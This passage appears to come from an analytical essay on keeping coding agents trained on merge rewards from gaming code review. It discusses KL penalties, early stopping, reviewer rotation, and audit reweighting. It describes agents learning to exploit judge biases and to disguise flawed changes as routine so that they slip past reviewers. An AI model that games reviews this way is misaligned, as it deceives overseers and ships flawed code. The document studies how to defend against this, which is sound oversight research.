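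The AI reviewer may also depend on the people it is meant to back up. GitHub uses developers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to identify problems with Copilot's comments. *CodeReviewBench* scores AI reviewers by how developers respond, and argues that this is hard to game because a company would have to change developers' behaviour on a large scale. That is a good defence against deliberate cheating, but the scores will still change if developers everywhere gradually stop responding to warnings. A benchmark with known bugs avoids this problem because its scores don't depend on developers' responses.

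### Limiting how far training goes

Trainers often add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, so that the agent maximises

reward − β · KL(current model ‖ starting model).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how differently the two models distribute probability over outputs, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *SWE-Critix* (2026) uses this kind of penalty to train a model that judges coding agents' work.

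If the agent is choosing between the careful and polished policies under lenient review, training with this penalty ends at

odds of polish = starting odds × exp(0.12/β),

where 0.12 is the difference in their rewards. With β = 0.1, an agent that begins with an equal mix ends up polishing 77% of the time instead of always. One that begins with 5% polish ends at about 15%. The penalty therefore protects best against habits that are rare at the start. It holds back useful habits in the same way, and Gupta and Joshi report that when trainers use it, even random errors in the reward can lower final accuracy rather than just delay it.

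Another option is to stop training before the agent finds a weakness in the reward, but that point is hard to predict. When researchers built eight biases into AI judges, models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. In another experiment, which treated a model's most common answer as correct, the reward kept rising even as its accuracy dropped from roughly 0.80 to 0.48 over some 260 steps.

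The trainer needs a trusted measurement to decide when to stop training. Random audits could provide it. If the merge rate climbs while the audit pass rate stays flat, that is a clear warning that reviewers are growing lenient. In continuous training such as Cursor's, the trainer would go back to an earlier version of the model instead of stopping.

### Changing how people review

Rotating reviewers could limit habituation. If a reviewer's false-accept rate starts at 0.20 and rises by two points a month, as it does in the earlier model when no failures are visible, it passes 0.29 in the fifth month, and polish begins to raise the agent's expected reward. Moving reviewers to other work every three months would keep the rate at or below 0.26, if the break restored their attention. Nobody seems to have tested this with coding agents. Rotation would also do little for reviewers who are short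 of time, as reviewers probably were at the company that doubled its output. New reviewers also know the code less well.

Smaller changes should be easier to check because reviewers have less code to search for flaws. But splitting the same work into more pull requests lengthens the review queue and lowers the share of pull requests that are flawed. It could also spread a bug across two changes that each look harmless.

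A team can save its reviewers' attention for risky changes by giving routine ones a quick check. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) describes an "Adaptive" setting that does this for AI reviews by matching their depth to each pull request. But the agent can influence how risky its work looks. If reviewers accept 10% of flawed changes in a deep review and 50% in a quick one, making a flawed change look routine raises its chance of being merged by 40 percentage points. Training on merges would therefore give the agent a strong incentive to learn to disguise flawed changes as routine.

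Random audits can remove this incentive if the team also audits some routine changes and divides by each group's own audit rate, q. Suppose auditors check half of the risky changes and 5% of the routine ones. An audited flawed merge then earns −1 if it looked risky and −19 if it looked routine. Counting the unaudited merges too, flawed merges in both groups average zero, so the agent gains nothing by disguising the risk. The auditors can still spend most of their time on the changes that could do the most harm.
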